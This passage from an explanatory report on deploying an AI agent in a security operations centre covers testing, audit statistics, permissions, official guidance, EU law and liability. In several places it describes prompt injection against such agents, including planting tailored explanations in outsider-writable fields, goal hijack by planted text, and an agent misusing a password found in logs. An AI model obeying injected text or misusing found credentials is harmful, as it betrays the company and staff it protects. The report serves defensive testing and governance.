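A month of silent running includes too few attacks to measure how often the agent misses them. If 0.5% of alerts come from attacks, the month would include only about 15 attack alerts, and an agent that caught them all could still have a true miss rate of up to 18%. Six months would include about 90, and catching them all would lower that limit to about 3%. Both limits are too low, because one intrusion can raise several alerts that are equally easy for the agent to catch. Silent running also can't reveal an attack that both the agent and the analyst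 missed.

Replaying past incidents tests the agent on more attacks in less time. The company gives the agent the original alerts and only the records that existed when each alert arrived. If the replay includes the analyst's notes or a later password reset, the agent can work out the answer without investigating. Past cases are a biased sample, since the company can replay only attacks that somebody noticed. Addington recommends replaying old records whenever staff change the rules of the action service, so that a fix for one incident doesn't block a valid response to another.

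Staff can also plant harmless test attacks, for example by signing in to a test account from a rented server abroad. If the agent escalates all 100 out of 100 such tests, its miss rate for similar attacks is probably below 3%. This estimate doesn't depend on how rare real attacks are, but it is weak evidence about attacks unlike the ones staff thought of. The company should also place harmless text in the fields that outsiders can write to and see whether the agent's verdict changes. This text should include tailored explanations as well as familiar injection phrases, because Pasquini and colleagues found that agents resisted all of the familiar phrases but accepted most of the tailored explanations.

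Staff should test the action service separately from the model. They can send it a forbidden request, an expired credential and a false record number, and it should refuse all three. They should also isolate a spare laptop through the VPN and confirm that the timer releases it, and switch the agent off for a day to see whether analysts can still handle the queue.

### Widening the permissions

The Australian guidance recommends starting with few permissions and adding more as the evidence improves. This company could sensibly begin by running the agent silently, then show its advice to analysts, then allow the mildest automatic actions, and finally let it isolate workstations. Every new model, instruction or tool can change the agent's behaviour, so the company needs to repeat the main tests after each change and be ready to withdraw a permission.

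The company will struggle to collect enough evidence on rare actions. It would need about 300 proposed isolations without a mistake to be 95% confident that at least 99% are correct, the level Microsoft claims for its own containment. That would take nearly three years at two a week. A mid-sized company therefore has to rely partly on the supplier's results from other customers, and it has good reason to demand the underlying counts.

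### What 3,000 clean audits prove

After deployment, the company can estimate how many attacks the agent misses by having analysts re-examine a random sample of the alerts it dismissed. If they check 3,000 and find no attacks, the agent may still have missed some that the sample left out by chance.

Let *m* be the share of all dismissals that are really attacks. The chance that one randomly chosen dismissal is harmless is 1 − *m*, so the chance that all *n* are harmless is (1 − *m*)*ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *m* at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

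(1 − *m*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

With *n* = 3,000, *m* is about 0.1%. The company can be fairly confident that at most one dismissal in 1,000 was an attack.

The company receives 36,500 alerts a year and the agent dismisses nearly all of them, so if one in 1,000 dismissals is wrong, the agent misses about 36 attack alerts a year. As with Direct-Prompt, this tiny share of the dismissals can be a large share of the attacks when real attacks are rare.

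| Base rate | Attack alerts in a year | Misses a clean audit can't rule out | Share of attack alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 730 | 36 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 183 | 36 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 37 | 36 | Nearly all |

In the last row, a program that dismisses every alert would still have a one-in-twenty chance of passing the audit.

The audit can show that an agent is unreliable more easily than it can show that one is reliable. If 0.2% of the dismissals were attacks, as in the Direct-Prompt example, a sample of 3,000 would contain about six attacks, and the chance of finding at least one would exceed 99%.

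The calculation also assumes auditors never make mistakes. At the miss rates in Bono's trial, the upper bound rises from 0.10% to 0.12% if auditors can't see the agent's verdict and to 0.19% if they can. Hiding the verdict therefore improves the audit, and the only drawback is that auditors lose the time they would have saved by reading it.

Time is the larger obstacle. At 45 minutes each, 3,000 investigations take 2,250 hours. An analyst who checked ten a day would need 300 working days, over a year's work, and the supplier may well change the model during that time. The result would then cover a mix of old and new versions.

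The company can make better use of a smaller budget by dividing the dismissals into groups. It might check every dismissal that concerns a critical server, a larger sample of those where the agent's searches found nothing, and a small random sample of the rest. That should find serious misses sooner. To estimate the share of all dismissals that were wrong, the company must weight each group's results by the group's size, because pooling them would give the riskiest groups too much influence. Planted attacks add a direct measure of the share of attacks missed.

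### What the official guidance asks for

Much of this design follows official advice, although no single document sets it out. NIST, the American standards agency, is writing a Cyber AI Profile to help organisations apply its existing cybersecurity framework to AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, divide the subject into securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. A SOC agent falls under the first two because it is both a defensive tool and a target.

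The Profile is voluntary and still a preliminary draft, which NIST published in December 2025 and discussed at a workshop in January 2026. The *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, published in August, was meant to inform the next draft, which does not appear to have come out by early December. A company can use the current text as a checklist, though it will probably change.

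CISA (2026), the American civilian cybersecurity agency, released more specific guidance on AI agents on 1 May with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It covers separate roles for reading and acting, short-lived credentials, human approval, ways to reverse actions, and logs that agents can't write to.

One of its recommendations, that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", is hard to reconcile with SOC work, because a SOC agent reads some of a company's most sensitive records. Australian guidance on cyber defence, published in the same month, describes AI sorting alerts from across a company and running response playbooks at machine speed, but limits autonomous actions to those that are narrow, approved in advance and reversible. The two documents are consistent only if "low-risk" refers mainly to what the agent can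 change. On a stricter reading that also covers what the agent can read, even the read-only agent in this design would break the recommendation.

In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) still said that AI agents could greatly strengthen defenders. It added that companies should increase autonomy only as their assurance matures and should keep a way to halt an agent.

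David C's NCSC article compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data separate, but a language model doesn't separate them and only predicts the next piece of text. David C concludes that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection and should rely on ordinary programs to limit what the model can do. If a company can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. The article also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

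OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, released its list of ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), who led the work, present the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* as a response to chatbots turning into agents that plan and act. Several of the risks match failures described earlier:

- Goal hijack, in which planted text redirects an agent, is what happened in the Ghostjacking demonstrations.
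- Cascading failures occur when one fault spreads between agents, as when a coding agent trusted Seer's false repair.
- Human-agent trust exploitation, in Auth0's summary, uses an agent's persuasiveness to lead people into unsafe actions. An analyst who approves a false diagnosis could be a victim of this.

The list also extends least privilege to what OWASP calls "least agency". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes this as giving an agent only the autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires. An agent with permission to isolate workstations has the same privilege whether it acts alone or waits for approval, but it has much less agency if it has to wait.

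Newer American documents cover incidents that agents themselves cause. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, though the practices may also apply to companies that use such agents. It defines a "control incident" as covering only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. A SOC agent that misuses a password it found in a log could fit that definition, but one that follows instructions planted by an attacker would not, so the company's own incident plan has to cover both. NIST (2026) is also revising its catalogue of attacks on AI agents, and comments on the draft close on 18 December.

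The OCC (2026), which supervises American national banks, has published a framework that its examiners can use to judge how banks use AI. It covers human control, testing, suppliers and records. Although this guidance is not law, a bank that ignored it would probably face difficult questions at its next examination.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act is binding, but its strictest rules, which cover "high-risk" uses, probably don't apply to an ordinary SOC agent. High-risk uses include AI that acts as a safety component of critical infrastructure, but the Act's introductory text says that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. An agent that also controlled equipment in a power station would be harder to classify.

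A security tool is more likely to count as high-risk for monitoring staff, because the Act lists AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour. A tool that looks for stolen accounts has a different purpose, but one that scores employees as possible insider threats might qualify. The employer would then have to assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell the affected workers before using it. A company that turned an ordinary SOC agent into a tool for judging staff could also take on a supplier's duties, because it would have changed the product's purpose.

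The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for workplace systems, so a company has to check which date is in force.

Two lighter duties are more relevant to most SOCs. Since February 2025, the Act has required companies to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, although the Commission has also proposed softening this duty. Suppliers must design any AI that talks to people so that those people know it is AI, unless that is obvious. This would matter for a product such as Dropzone's, which messages employees directly.

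### Data protection and incident reporting

The GDPR applies to almost any SOC agent used on staff in the EU, whatever the agent's status under the AI Act. It limits what an employer may collect and search, and it restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Locking a clerk's account for an hour probably doesn't have such an effect, but automatically ending a contractor's access, and with it their income, might.

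The restriction on automated decisions can apply even when a manager signs off. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an employer that dismissed someone mainly because of an AI agent's verdict could fall under the restriction even if a person signed the letter.

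The agent's supplier normally handles personal data on the company's behalf. The GDPR requires a contract that limits the supplier to the company's instructions. The supplier also needs the company's permission before passing data to another processor, such as a model developer. If the supplier uses the logs to train its own models, it generally becomes responsible for that use in its own right.

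The supplier must also report a data breach to the company without undue delay. The company then normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, requires many medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident.

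Neither law specifies whether a company is "aware" of an incident when its agent has identified it but nobody has read the alert. A company would be unwise to rely on that delay. If the agent recorded a correct verdict at 2.00 and nobody opened it until the following afternoon, a regulator could reasonably ask why.

### Who answers for a wrong action

An agent has no legal responsibility, so a person or company has to answer for what it does. In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in Canada ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had been misinformed by its website chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling does not bind other courts, but they would probably also reject a company's attempt to blame its SOC agent.

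In most cases, the company that uses the agent answers first and may then try to recover its losses from the supplier.

| What goes wrong | Who answers first | Who else may have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| The agent isolates the payment server and orders fail | The company, under its contracts with customers | The supplier, if it broke its contract, usually up to a cap |
| The agent exposes employees' private mail | The company, to employees and the regulator | The supplier, if it broke its own GDPR duties or the company's instructions |
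| The agent dismisses a real attack | The company, if its security was inadequate | The supplier, if it promised a level of detection or was negligent |

Security vendors' contracts can cap their liability far below the damage a failure causes. After the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage, Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million and sued. CrowdStrike said its contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025, a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to pursue claims including gross negligence, to which the cap might not apply. Few mid-sized companies could afford such a lawsuit, so the contract they sign matters more to them.

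Compensation is usually harder to get from the model developer, which typically has a contract with the supplier rather than the company and limits what it will pay under its terms. A company that builds its own agent on the developer's model deals with the developer directly but also takes on the supplier's role. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as an area for future work, so official guidance doesn't yet settle who is responsible either.

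New EU rules will change little about this for businesses. From 9 December 2026, a revised directive will treat software, including AI, as a product whose maker can be liable for defects without proof of fault. But it covers harm to individuals, such as injury, damaged property or lost personal data, and not companies' lost sales. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

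Good records help to establish who was at fault. A decision log would show whether the supplier's product or the company's own settings caused a mistake. It would protect a company that chose sensible limits and followed them, but it could equally prove that the company allowed its agent to isolate payment servers without approval. Addington calls the log a "liability shield" because it moves the question from why the AI failed to whether the company's policy was correct, but this is too optimistic.

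The Australian guidance on cyber defence includes questions to ask suppliers before signing a contract, such as who is accountable for an error, what data the supplier keeps and what happens if the AI fails. For a SOC agent, the contract should also require notice before the supplier changes the model, access to the full record after an incident and a deadline for reporting stolen credentials. Without notice of a model change, the company could be relying on tests of a model it no longer uses.
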